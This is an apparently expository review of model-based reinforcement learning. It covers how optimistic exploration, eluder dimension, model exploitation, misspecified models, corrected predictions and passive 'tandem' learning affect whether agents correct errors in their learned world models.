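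Greedy planning did as well as H-UCRL on two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher, where the reward rises steadily as the arm or the object nears the goal. Curi and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that greedy planning is enough when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. To check whether the reward made the difference, they changed Reacher so that the arm earned the reward only close to the goal. H-UCRL then outperformed greedy planning, particularly with larger penalties. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, H-UCRL did better even without a penalty. These results are averages over five runs.

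Posterior sampling did worse than the theory suggests. The agents used an ensemble of five neural networks, and posterior sampling picked one to use for a whole episode. A network may predict good outcomes on one stretch of the route and poor outcomes on the next, so perhaps none of the five predicted that the whole manoeuvre would be worthwhile. H-UCRL could use the favourable end of the range of predictions at every step.

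### SOMBRL: uncertainty as a reward

H-UCRL needs one extra control for every number in the state. A common simulated humanoid has 67 of these and 21 real controls, so the planner would have to choose 88 values per step instead of 21. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, replaced the extra controls with a bonus. Their agent plans with the mean prediction μ, as a greedy agent would, but adds the model's uncertainty to the reward:

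r(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

Unlike the bonus in Dyna-Q+, this one doesn't grow back with time, but fades as the agent collects data.

The gap between a policy's predicted and true returns is a sum of model errors along the imagined run, and each error is at most some multiple of σ at that step. If λ is large enough, the bonuses along the run add up to at least the amount by which the model could underestimate the policy. The bonus therefore makes the agent optimistic. With high probability, the predicted return plus bonuses is at least the true return for every policy at once, including the best one.

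The agent's regret in an episode is then at most its optimistic prediction minus its real return. In one version of the proof, Sukhija and colleagues show that this difference is at most (λ² + 2λ) times the uncertainty along the path the agent actually takes. An episode with high regret must therefore pass through states where the agent has a lot to learn.

Over N episodes, the total regret is at most of order Γ^(3/2) √N, where Γ is the most information that N episodes could yield about the dynamics. For simple models, Γ grows only logarithmically with N. Ignoring Γ, running a hundred times as many episodes multiplies the bound on total regret by ten and divides the bound on average regret per episode by ten. The bound doesn't contain H-UCRL's factor βᴺ, and similar bounds hold for discounted returns and for a single long run without resets. These results assume Gaussian process models and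 a λ as large as the theory requires. The large-scale experiments used ensembles and tuned λ automatically, so there is no guarantee that those agents were optimistic enough.

Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to three existing agents and compared each with its greedy version:

- They first used the 2019 agent of Janner and colleagues, which plans from numerical states. The optimistic version did best on every task. On versions of Mountain Car and Cart-Pole with rare rewards, it solved the task and the greedy versions failed.
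- Dreamer learns from camera images. The bonus made little difference on most tasks, but it helped on Finger Spin and on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored. When the researchers added a cost for large actions to Cart-Pole and Finger Spin, plain Dreamer failed at both and the optimistic version did much better.
- The third agent drove a real remote-controlled car, which had to drift into a parking position. The optimistic version learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The greedy version learned it in one of five attempts and otherwise settled on not moving from the start.

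In simulation, the greedy and optimistic cars did about equally well when the reward gave feedback all the way to the parking position. The greedy car fell behind as the researchers made the reward rarer.

### Evidence that errors can help

In these tests, greedy planning failed when the model undervalued something good. Overestimates, however, can help. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. The agents learn action values directly, without a model, but the bias works in a similar way. From the start, the agent can go right and receive 0, or go left to a state with eight actions. Each of the eight gives a random reward within 1 of a mean of either +0.1 or −0.1. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates the value of going left because it takes the highest of eight noisy estimates. A variant, Double Q-learning, tends to underestimate it.

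With a mean of +0.1, Q-learning found the right answer fastest, while Double Q-learning settled on the wrong side. With a mean of −0.1, Double Q-learning was fastest, but Q-learning eventually found the right answer too. So overestimation slowed the agent down, whereas underestimation could leave it permanently wrong. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the permanent failure, since every agent made random moves 10% of the time and Double Q-learning's learning rule kept pushing the estimates down.

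Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, reported early signs that errors in a learned model can also help exploration. They compared five designs for a model that plans from camera images, on seven simulated control tasks. First, each design learned online from data that it had collected itself. Then the researchers pooled the data from all the designs and trained every design on the same pool. If only accuracy mattered, the ranking should stay roughly the same. On a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, it changed a lot:

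| What the model predicts | Score online | Score with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed state; reward from that state | 645 | 552 |
| Compressed state; reward from predicted images | 541 | 383 |
| Images; reward from predicted images | 373 | 568 |
| Images; reward from the network's internal state | 251 | 731 |
| Reward only | 156 | 300 |

The design that did best with shared data came fourth online, so it must have collected worse data than the designs that ranked above it. Comparing rankings between the two settings is more reliable than comparing scores, because the shared pool was five times as large as each design's own data, and the shared-data scores are the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, while the online scores are averages. However, on the task of making a simulated cheetah run, the five designs ranked in the same order in both settings.

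The researchers then made smaller, less accurate versions of two of the designs and let them learn online. Versions with larger errors in predicted reward tended to score higher in 10 of the 14 combinations of design and task. But the two designs gave opposite results on four of the seven tasks. For the walking robot, the correlation between reward error and score was +0.94 for one design and −0.84 for the other. Versions that predicted images more accurately scored higher in 13 of the 14 combinations.

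Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some model error leads to optimistic exploration, which produces better data for later models. They stress that this is only one possible interpretation and that their results don't show that worse predictions improve exploration. A model that fits its data very closely might instead undervalue unfamiliar states and keep the planner near those already in the data. They also limit their conclusions to agents that plan without a learned policy and train on a fixed amount of data.

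The researchers' follow-up test gave mixed results. They trained the models only on low-reward states of the cheetah task and checked their predictions for high-reward states. If accidental optimism explained good exploration, the designs that did best online should have predicted high rewards for those states, but the two best designs underestimated the rewards. One design did extrapolate to high rewards, but it scored only 233 online, compared with 447 and 426 for the best two. The researchers suspect that it was too optimistic.

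A comparison with a perfect model gives the idea some further support. On the Reacher task, a planner using the true simulator scored 85, while planners using learned models scored between 480 and 801. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and from most positions a perfect model predicts no reward within that distance. A faulty model may predict some reward there, which would lead the planner to move the arm, but it may also have learned something useful about which positions lie near the goal.

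The study shows that good predictions and good exploration do not always occur together, but it does not show that optimism is the reason. The 2025 results with Dreamer are consistent with this. On most image-based tasks, a deliberate exploration bonus added little, so the greedy agent was probably exploring enough already, helped by the randomness in its policy. On Venture, the greedy agent did not explore enough, even with that randomness and any accidental optimism.

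### When optimism wastes trials

An optimistic agent tests every plan that might be good, which can be far too many in a large environment. Zhang (2022), in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is a serious problem with neural networks. When there is little data, the most favourable model that fits it can be highly unrealistic. The agent pursues the return this model predicts, rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible models, and then repeats the process with another. Posterior sampling has a similar problem, because the sampled model, and therefore the policy, can change drastically from one episode to the next. For some simple neural networks, the regret bounds for both methods become too weak to guarantee any learning.

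Zhang's alternative, CDPO, first finds the best policy for the single model that fits the data best. Then, among policies close to that one, it looks for the policy with the highest average return over many plausible models. In a row of 8 or 15 states where moving right is always best, CDPO soon had accurate values for moving right and stayed uncertain about moving left. Posterior sampling explored both directions and had higher regret. On Half-Cheetah, CDPO learned faster than H-UCRL and reached a higher return, but on the pendulum all the methods eventually did equally well.

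Zhang also states a theorem that CDPO's expected regret is at most three times the bound for posterior sampling. The example with two plans seems to contradict it. If the untried plan's estimated value is 4, with a standard deviation of 2, both steps of CDPO favour the known plan worth 5, so the agent never tests the untried one. Averaged over the untried plan's possible values, its regret is about 0.4 per episode forever, while posterior sampling soon tests the plan and stops incurring this regret. The proof needs the model's uncertainty to shrink along the plans that posterior sampling would choose, but CDPO may never try those plans. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CDPO than the theorem. They show that a cautious agent can perform better when the good options already look good on average.

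In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) found another weakness in H-UCRL. They tested it on a robot that earns reward by visiting valuable cells on a map. H-UCRL failed to reach the best level of performance within 200,000 steps, even when it was given the true reward function. They suspect that H-UCRL's extra controls steered the imagined robot into rewarding states that the real one couldn't reach.

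Their own method, HOT-GP, is optimistic only about rewards. It fits a joint model of the next state and the reward, draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, and then uses the expected next state given that reward. It excludes the lowest 10% of the range at first, and raises this to 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the setting, as the model becomes more reliable during training.

The best level of optimism depended on the task. In a simple U-shaped maze, greedy planning did as well as any version of HOT-GP. In a larger maze with several dead ends, greedy planning learned nothing useful, and the most optimistic setting did best. The middle setting worked best for the map task, where imagining five steps ahead instead of one worsened the results. Bayrooti and colleagues conclude that optimism based on an inaccurate model harms learning.

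### Cautious in imagination, optimistic in reality

Many agents use their model both to train a policy on imagined experience and to choose actions in the real environment. During imagined training, the policy learns something false from a model error, but acting on the same error in the real environment produces the data that corrects it. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalizes uncertainty in imagined experience and rewards it in the real environment.

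Before each step, COPlanner takes a handful of actions that the current policy suggests, typically five, and simulates each about five steps ahead. It measures uncertainty by how much the models in an ensemble disagree, and scores each action by

predicted reward + α × uncertainty

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. In the main experiments with numerical states, α was −2 for imagined experience and +1 for real actions. The policy learns only from ordinary rewards, so it is not trained to seek uncertainty for its own sake.

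Wang and colleagues added this to Janner and colleagues' 2019 agent and to DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer. Final performance rose by an average of 16.9% on one set of tasks with numerical states, 32.8% on another and 9.6% on tasks with camera images. The agents also needed less data. On one walking task, the modified agent reached a score of 700 after about 60,000 real steps instead of 100,000.

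COPlanner has no guarantee like H-UCRL's. It considers only actions the policy already suggests, and its bonus covers only a few steps, so it could miss a reward at the end of a long, penalized route.

The researchers tested each half of the method separately on four tasks. Optimism in real actions clearly helped on all four. Caution in imagination helped less on its own, and it sometimes hurt on the image-based tasks. It slowed early learning on a hopping task, and in one run of Cart-Pole with rare rewards the agent never learned to solve the task. A likely reason is that caution also removes accidental optimism. A policy that has learned to avoid everything uncertain no longer acts on the model's overestimates in the real environment, so the agent needs a deliberate bonus to replace them. Combining caution and optimism gave the best results.

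## How many corrections are needed, and which ones the model cannot absorb

When an agent acts on an overestimate and retrains, it removes one error, and the planner switches to the plan that now looks best, which may also be overrated. The number of corrections needed depends on how much each observation reveals about plans the agent hasn't tried. If the model is a small table of states, the agent soon corrects all its errors. If the model is a neural network, the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and some errors remain no matter how much the agent retrains it.

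### Counting the surprises

Sutton and Barto's first maze has 47 open squares and four moves, so a table that models it has 188 entries. If the maze never changes, one visit corrects an entry permanently, so the agent can make at most 188 corrections. If outcomes are random, each entry needs many visits, but the table still has 188 entries.

In a tabular model, visiting one entry reveals nothing about the others. Most other models generalise, so one observation changes many predictions, for better or worse. Theorists measure this effect with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains it as the number of times a model that fits all earlier decisions can still be wrong about a new one.

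To find it, take a class of candidate models, a true function f* and a tolerance ε, and line up test points x₁, x₂, and so on. The point xₜ can still cause a surprise if the class contains a model f with

|f(xₜ) − f*(xₜ)| > ε, although the sum of (f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))² over all earlier points is at most ε²

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point can still cause a surprise.

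Linear models have a small eluder dimension. Suppose an action is a list of d numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Once the agent has tried d actions that point in independent directions, it can work out all the weights, because every other action is a combination of those d actions. If the model only has to fit approximately, the eluder dimension is at most of order d log(1/ε), according to *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022).

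The eluder dimension of a model class limits how often an agent's predicted return can be badly wrong. Suppose that nothing is random, that the class contains the true model, and that the agent always plans with a model that fits all its past returns exactly. Then the number of times its return differs from the prediction by more than ε is at most the eluder dimension at scale ε. This holds for both greedy and optimistic planners, but it limits regret only for optimistic ones, because a greedy planner can stop making such errors without ever trying a better policy that its model underrates.

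If outcomes are random, the agent needs several observations to settle each question. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) proved that the regret of posterior sampling over T steps then grows, up to logarithmic factors, at most like

√(d_K × d_E × T)

Here d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, another measure of how rich the model class is. Quadrupling the eluder dimension doubles the bound.

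### A peak that could be anywhere

This reassuring count breaks down for even very simple neural networks. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks with a single ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their example, an action a is a direction in d-dimensional space, and its reward is

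ReLU(w·a − 0.9)

where w is an unknown direction. The reward is zero unless the action points within about 26 degrees of w. In three dimensions, one direction in 20 meets this condition. In ten dimensions it is about one in 12,500, and in twenty about one in 70 million.

A trial that returns zero rules out only the values of w within 26 degrees of the action. The peak could still lie in any other direction, so the model may make an enormous number of further wrong predictions. Dong and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of one-layer networks grows exponentially with d, and that any algorithm may need exponentially many trials to get close to the best reward on problems of this kind.

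The second proof matters because a large eluder dimension doesn't always make a problem hard. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* also finds an exponential eluder dimension for a single ReLU unit, but calls the measure overly pessimistic because a different algorithm can do better on the class it considers.

An optimistic agent can need exponentially many trials even when the true reward is simple. In another theorem of Dong and colleagues, the reward is linear, so an agent that knew this would need only d trials. But the agent's model class consists of two-layer networks, which can also represent a linear reward with a narrow peak added somewhere. Each optimistic trial eliminates only an exponentially small share of the candidate peaks, which is an extreme case of the problem that Zhang described. The difficulty comes entirely from the network's flexibility,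 since the environment contains no peak.

### Settling for a local optimum

Dong and colleagues respond by setting a weaker goal. Their algorithm, ViOlin, looks for a policy that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be better. In each round, it retrains its model and then takes the action with the highest average prediction, without optimism, much as a greedy agent does. The main difference is that ViOlin trains its model to match the slope and curvature of the reward around the previous action, as well as the reward of the latest actions. The agent measures the slope and curvature by trying actions a tiny distance away.

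Suppose the reward has a nonzero slope g at the previous action. If the model has the right slope, it predicts an improvement of at least g²/(2L) for some other action, where L is a limit on how sharply the reward can curve. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction, so the predicted improvement is at least that large. If the prediction for this new action is also accurate, the real reward rises by the predicted amount. With a slope of 0.4 and L = 2, the reward rises by at least 0.04. The reward therefore keeps rising until the agent nears a local optimum or its predictions are wrong, and the training method limits how often they can be wrong.

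For two-layer networks, the total shortfall from a local optimum over T trials grows at most like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on d. The agent may need 16 times as many trials to halve the average shortfall.

The version for reinforcement learning is even closer to ordinary retraining. The agent fits the model to the next states it observed under its current and previous policies, and needs no extra measurements of slope. The policy must be partly random, because random variation in the actions shows how small changes would affect the return. The proof also requires a deterministic environment, a model class that contains the true model, and values that change smoothly with the state and the policy.

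This is probably the best theoretical support for self-correction without deliberate exploration, but a local optimum can be a poor result. In the example with the hidden peak, every action in the flat region is a local optimum because small changes leave the reward at zero. ViOlin meets its guarantee there with zero reward. If every local optimum is also a global one, as with linear rewards, the guarantee covers the best policy too.

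### Why the model still ranks some policies wrongly

The eluder dimension counts errors in predicted values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) instead examines whether a model ranks policies correctly. It defines two transition models as exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that π has the higher value under one model and π′ has the higher value under the other. In practice, one of the two models is the real environment.

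This definition is broader than the usual meaning of model exploitation, because the planner doesn't have to choose either policy. In the route example, the first model ranked the bridge above the road, although the road was actually better. Retraining corrected that pair, but the new model still wrongly ranks the road above the tunnel, so it is still exploitable under this definition.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. Any other model reverses the true order of some pair of policies, so its errors cannot be limited to milder ones, such as giving two policies the same value when one is better.

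A small example shows why. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and turns left with probability p at the first and q at the second. Each left turn has a 50% chance of earning a prize worth 2, and right turns earn nothing. The true return is p + q. The model is right about the first junction but predicts that a left turn at the second always earns the prize, so it predicts a return of p + 2q. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and q falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the true return rises from 1.00 to 1.01, while the predicted return falls from 1.50 to 1.49.

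The general proof uses the same idea. Values change smoothly with the action probabilities, so each of the two value functions has a direction of steepest increase at every policy. If these directions differ at any policy, some small step from it raises one value and lowers the other; otherwise, the two rankings are identical. The result still holds if the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

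The theorem does not apply when the planner is limited to a short list of policies, but the planner may still exploit the model. Earlier work showed that, under mild conditions, for any finite list of policies there is a wrong but harmless reward function, meaning one that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same claim fails for transition models.

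### A horizon for safe planning

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines ε-exploitation, where each model must prefer its favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

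The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the model's error δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon to only 101 steps.

Solving the formula for ε gives the largest reversal possible at a given horizon. With δ = 0.01, this is about 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 at γ = 0.9, and about 50 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The formula cannot be improved for the worst case, but many models with the same δ will do much better.

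These theorems compare two fixed models and don't involve data or retraining. Each retrained model is also fixed, so the theorems apply to it too, and retraining will almost never remove every reversal. But the remaining reversals may not make the agent perform any worse. In the junction example, always turning left is the best policy in both the model and reality, so the planner chooses correctly despite countless reversals among the other policies.

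Retraining may also leave the safe horizon unchanged, because δ is the model's largest error anywhere. If the model is completely wrong about a single action that the agent never tries, δ stays at 1 and the safe horizon at 1 + ε, however accurate the model becomes elsewhere. The agent can still act well, but this formula can't guarantee it.

### When no available model is right

So far, an agent could always fix an error it observed, which requires a model class that can represent the truth. Suppose two ferries cross a river, and the model's designer assumed that they share a fixed amount of traffic, so their predicted returns always add up to 10. In reality, each ferry returns 3. The model correctly predicts that a road returns 4.

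After the agent takes the first ferry, retraining lowers the estimate for that ferry to 3, which raises the estimate for the second to 7. The agent then takes the second ferry and also gets 3. The model fits the two observations best by estimating 5 for each ferry. Both ferries still look better than the road, so the agent keeps alternating between them and loses 1 on every trip. Each trip returns about 2 less than predicted, and more data cannot close this gap.

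Ross and Bagnell call a guarantee agnostic if it holds even when the model class doesn't contain the true dynamics. They split the model's average prediction error into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a modelling error that remains, the smallest error any model in the class can achieve on the training data. With γ = 0.95 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, their bound allows a modelling error of 0.01 to cause a loss of 3.8 out of a possible 20, even if the training data match both the learned policy and its competitor perfectly.

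Their iterative method refits the model to all the data collected so far. Over many rounds, its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the ferry example, the agent's model already meets that standard. With equal numbers of trips on the two ferries, no model in the class can do better than predicting 5 for each, but the model that does so still ranks the routes wrongly.

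When some error is unavoidable, the training method determines where it occurs. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which only one decision matters. One available model is right about that decision and wrong everywhere else, and the other is wrong only there. If the decision takes up one step in twenty, the second model has far fewer prediction errors, so ordinary training selects it and the agent makes the wrong choice. More data of the same kind would not change the selection. Vemula and colleagues instead train the model to predict next states with the right value, so mistakes that affect the return count for more.

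### Errors that grow in imagined runs

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses "self-correcting" in a different sense, to describe a model that recovers from its own mistakes during an imagined run, whether or not the agent ever acts on them.

The example is a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, gains 10 for a hit, and gains 10 more if the hit is in line with the target's moving bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the current image. One image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model sometimes predicts the wrong position for it, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

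This small flaw ruins planning. A misplaced bullseye creates an image that never occurs in the game, so the model has no training data for it and makes more mistakes on the next step. After a few steps, whole targets disappear. The agent can't fix this by playing more, because real games never produce these images.

Talvitie therefore runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the real next image from its own faulty image. In the 2017 tests, this produced a good policy where standard training had failed. Standard training did better when the bullseyes stood still, which made a perfect model possible.

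The method can penalise a correct model if the environment is random. When a coin toss decides the next state, the imagined toss differs from the real one half the time. Training can also make errors worse. If a target has disappeared from the imagined image but is still in the real one, the model learns that targets appear out of nowhere, which leads to even stranger images in the next round. With one model for all steps and 15-step training runs, performance first rose and then collapsed, even though the model class contained a perfect model. Using a separate model for each step of the imagined run prevented the collapse.

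### Adding the correction to the prediction

Another remedy leaves the faulty model as it is and adjusts its predictions with recorded data. Fröhlich, Lefarov and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, use the model only to predict how the outcome would change if the agent acted differently. Suppose the agent was in state ŝ, took action â and reached state ŝ′, and let f be the model's average prediction. For a new state s and action a at the same time step, the corrected prediction is

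next state = ŝ′ + f(s, a) − f(ŝ, â)

Suppose a car reached a speed of 2.0 when the model had predicted 2.5. For slightly more throttle, the model predicts 2.8, so the corrected prediction is 2.0 + 2.8 − 2.5 = 2.3. If the agent repeats the recorded action from the recorded state, the two model terms cancel and the prediction equals the observed speed, however inaccurate the model is.

For a deterministic policy, the corrections therefore remove the on-policy error entirely, given enough recorded runs. The model class no longer has to be able to represent the true dynamics along the agent's own path. The model's errors still matter for any other policy, though. Fröhlich and colleagues show that the real improvement from one policy to the next is at least the predicted improvement minus the model's errors in valuing the old and new policies. The corrections remove the error for the old policy,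 but they help with the error for the new one only if it stays close to the old. They therefore consider the method unsuitable for wide-ranging exploration like that of H-UCRL.

In 2021, they tested the corrections on a variant of Janner and colleagues' 2019 agent. The corrections made little difference on four standard robot tasks. On versions of the same tasks in another simulator, where the starting positions varied more, the uncorrected agent learned little or nothing, while the corrected one learned good policies. The uncorrected agent also learned to balance a pole when it received the pole's angle directly, but failed when it received the angle's sine and cosine. The corrected agent succeeded with either input.

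### Values of states that do not exist

An agent can also make mistakes by giving a value to a state it can never reach. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with BorderWorld, a grid whose outer squares are off limits. A neural network that has learned that "west" usually moves the agent one square left will probably predict the same at the edge, placing the agent in a forbidden square.

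A Dyna agent then updates the value of going west from the edge towards the value of the forbidden square. No real experience ever updates the forbidden square's value directly, so it stays close to its initial setting or whatever the network happened to produce. If it is high, the agent heads for the wall. Actually hitting the wall lowers the value of going west, but planning with the same faulty prediction raises it again. Aminmansour and colleagues explain this with the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, which is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated ones can hold back learning.

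The test used a model that was perfect except at the border, and all values started high. Three versions of Dyna that updated the values of real squares towards those of imagined ones soon stopped improving, and high values spread inwards from the border. Two versions that used only the values of real squares kept collecting reward. The better of these on most tasks uses a backward model to predict which states could have come before a real state, then updates those, so false values at the border can't spread to real squares.

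In BorderWorld, retraining could fix the problem, because a few bumps would teach the model that the wall is solid, and the value of the forbidden square would no longer matter. The researchers doubted that this would be enough in larger environments, where a network that improves in one region may get worse in another. They tested this by retraining learned models every 32 steps on three standard tasks. The versions that relied on simulated states still generally did worse than the backward version, clearly so on two of the tasks, and had little or no advantage over learning without a model. The experiments don't isolate false values as the cause, since the versions also differ in how quickly they spread information about rewards.

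The paper also notes that retraining doesn't help when the estimated value is too low, because the agent stays away and doesn't collect the data that would correct the error.

### Old data that outweigh the new

In Sutton's table, a new observation immediately replaces the old entry. Agents with neural networks usually keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so the network doesn't forget places the agent rarely visits. If the environment changes, the buffer still contains data from before the change.

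Suppose an agent has reached a goal 900 times and received a reward of 4 each time. The reward then drops to 1, and another goal offers 2. If the model predicts the average of all the stored rewards, the agent has to collect the lower reward more than 1,800 times before the prediction falls below 2. Each time the agent acts on the overestimate, it observes the true reward, but one observation barely changes the average. The correction takes longer if the agent practised for longer before the change, because the average then includes more of the old rewards.

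*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) used a test with these same rewards. After the drop, the agent trains while confined to a zone around the first goal. It passes if it then heads for the second goal when it starts elsewhere. Earlier work had shown that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that plan with neural-network models, fail this test.

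Changing the size of the buffer doesn't solve the problem. A large buffer keeps the outdated rewards, while a small one soon fills with data from the zone, so the model forgets the rest of the environment, including the way to the second goal. The researchers instead delete the oldest samples near each new one and keep the rest. To decide which states are near each other, they train a separate network on random play at the start, so that states a few actions apart count as close. With this change, both agents adapted much better on a simulated robot arm. In a larger environment, random play might not reach enough states for the network to learn which ones are close.

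*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) keeps the old data and trains the model more often on newer states. In one test, the researchers placed an object in the environment after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million. If they emptied the buffer when they removed the object, the model's predictions about it became much worse. An agent that kept its data and prioritized newer states forgot far less.

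## What happens when an agent gets the same data but cannot act

Data from an agent's own actions might help it correct its errors just because it has more data, or because the data cover the plans it overrates. To find out which, researchers give a second agent all the data that the first one collects, but don't let it learn from its own actions.

The route example shows why it might matter which agent makes the trips. Suppose there is also a mountain track with a true return of 1. The first agent predicted 3 for the track and never took it, so its records cover only the bridge, which returned 2, and the road, which returned 5. A second agent starts with different errors and predicts 7 for the track. After training on the first agent's records, it predicts the bridge and the road perfectly but still ranks the track first. One trip of its own would correct that prediction. If it can't learn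 from its own trips, it will keep choosing the track and getting 1, while the first agent gets 5.

### A second network on the same stream of games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney ran this test on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They borrowed the idea from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked the movements of two young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that decided where the pair went developed adequate vision.

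In the Atari version, two neural networks start from different random weights. Both learn action values directly, without a world model. The first plays and learns in the usual way. The second trains on the same batches of experience in the same order, and the researchers let it play only to measure its score. The data were good enough for the first network to learn from, but the second usually did much worse. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect.

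The two networks tended to agree about the actions that the first network normally took and disagree about the others. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the second network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training. The first network could test its overestimates by playing, but the second could learn only from the first network's data, which might contain hardly any examples of the actions it overrated.

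Overestimation doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A network that learns action values bases each training target partly on an estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping, and it means one inflated value can inflate others. In four games, the researchers took these estimates from the first network instead of the second. The second network then stopped overestimating relative to the first, but it still learned poorly in all but the easiest games. Small errors about rarely tried actions are probably enough to cause this, since a few wrong moves can take the network to states that the data barely cover.

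When the first network made more random moves, and so tried more of the actions it didn't favour, the second network came closer to the first's score. Storing more past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the failure. Extra training on the same data made the second network worse, so the failure wasn't caused by too little training.

### An exact copy also fails

To rule out the different starting weights as the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network for a while, froze it and made an exact copy. The frozen network kept playing, and the copy trained on the new data this produced. The copy therefore started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, but its score soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

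The copy failed even when it only had to predict the returns of the recorded games, an ordinary prediction problem with no bootstrapping. It learned to predict those returns accurately, but its estimates for actions that the frozen network rarely took were often wrong. When it rated one of these actions above the right one, its policy changed but the frozen network's didn't, so the data rarely included the results of the new action.

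Data from a good policy can therefore stop being enough as soon as the learner's policy moves away from that policy. The collapse was somewhat slower when the copy trained on a fixed store of earlier games. Those games came from many successive versions of the network, so they probably covered more actions.

The flexibility of the networks also seems to contribute. The second network performed as well as the first when it shared all of the first network's layers except the last and trained only its own last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, because a flexible network will eventually make a harmful prediction about something missing from the data.

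### The same test with a world model

None of these agents had a learned model to exploit. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, which fits a world model to stored experience and then trains its policy and value estimates entirely on runs that the model imagines. They used 31 simulated tasks: 18 in robot control, eight with a robot arm and five small arcade games. On each task they compared three agents:

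- The active agent collects its own data for a million time steps and learns as it goes.
- The tandem agent trains on the active agent's batches in their original order, like the second network in the Atari experiment.
- The passive agent draws at random from everything the active agent had collected by the end, so it sees the successful late runs from the start.

The tandem and passive agents do as much training as the active agent, but their own runs serve only as tests.

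Both offline agents generally scored lower than the active one, and the tandem agent did worst. Their models also made much larger errors on the agents' own test runs. The researchers measured these errors with the world-model loss, which combines errors in predicting the next state, the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.

The problem is especially clear in a maze task, where the agent has to move a ball from the top left corner to the bottom right. Only the active agent learned to do it. Chen and colleagues counted how often each cell along a trained agent's path appeared in the stored data. The median was 650 times for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. All three had learned from the same million steps, but the two offline agents took paths with 12 to 18 times less data than the active agent's path.

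The offline agents started to go the wrong way in familiar cells where the model was still accurate, so the visit counts don't show why they left those cells. Chen and colleagues think the policies had already gone wrong during training, by exploiting model errors that the active agent had never needed to correct.

The value estimates fit this explanation. The researchers compared the return each agent predicted at the start of a test run with the discounted return it then received. The offline agents kept predicting high returns for runs that earned little, and their average gap between predicted and actual return stayed much larger than the active agent's throughout training. This is the same visible gap as in the route example, but these agents can't retrain on what they see.

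The measurement is rough because each true value comes from a single run. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, even the active agent's error was larger than the true value. Overestimation did less damage on some tasks than on others. For example, it seemed to affect a passive agent less when the agent controlled a running four-legged robot from camera images.

### How one bad action leads to the next

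When an offline agent enters an unfamiliar state, its model may represent that state incorrectly. The policy then acts on the wrong representation, which can take the agent somewhere even less familiar. Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic cycle. In one maze run, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was still far away. In a running task, the simulated cheetah turned over.

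An agent sometimes returns to familiar states by accident. In the maze, this didn't help for long because the faulty policy soon steered the ball into another unfamiliar area.

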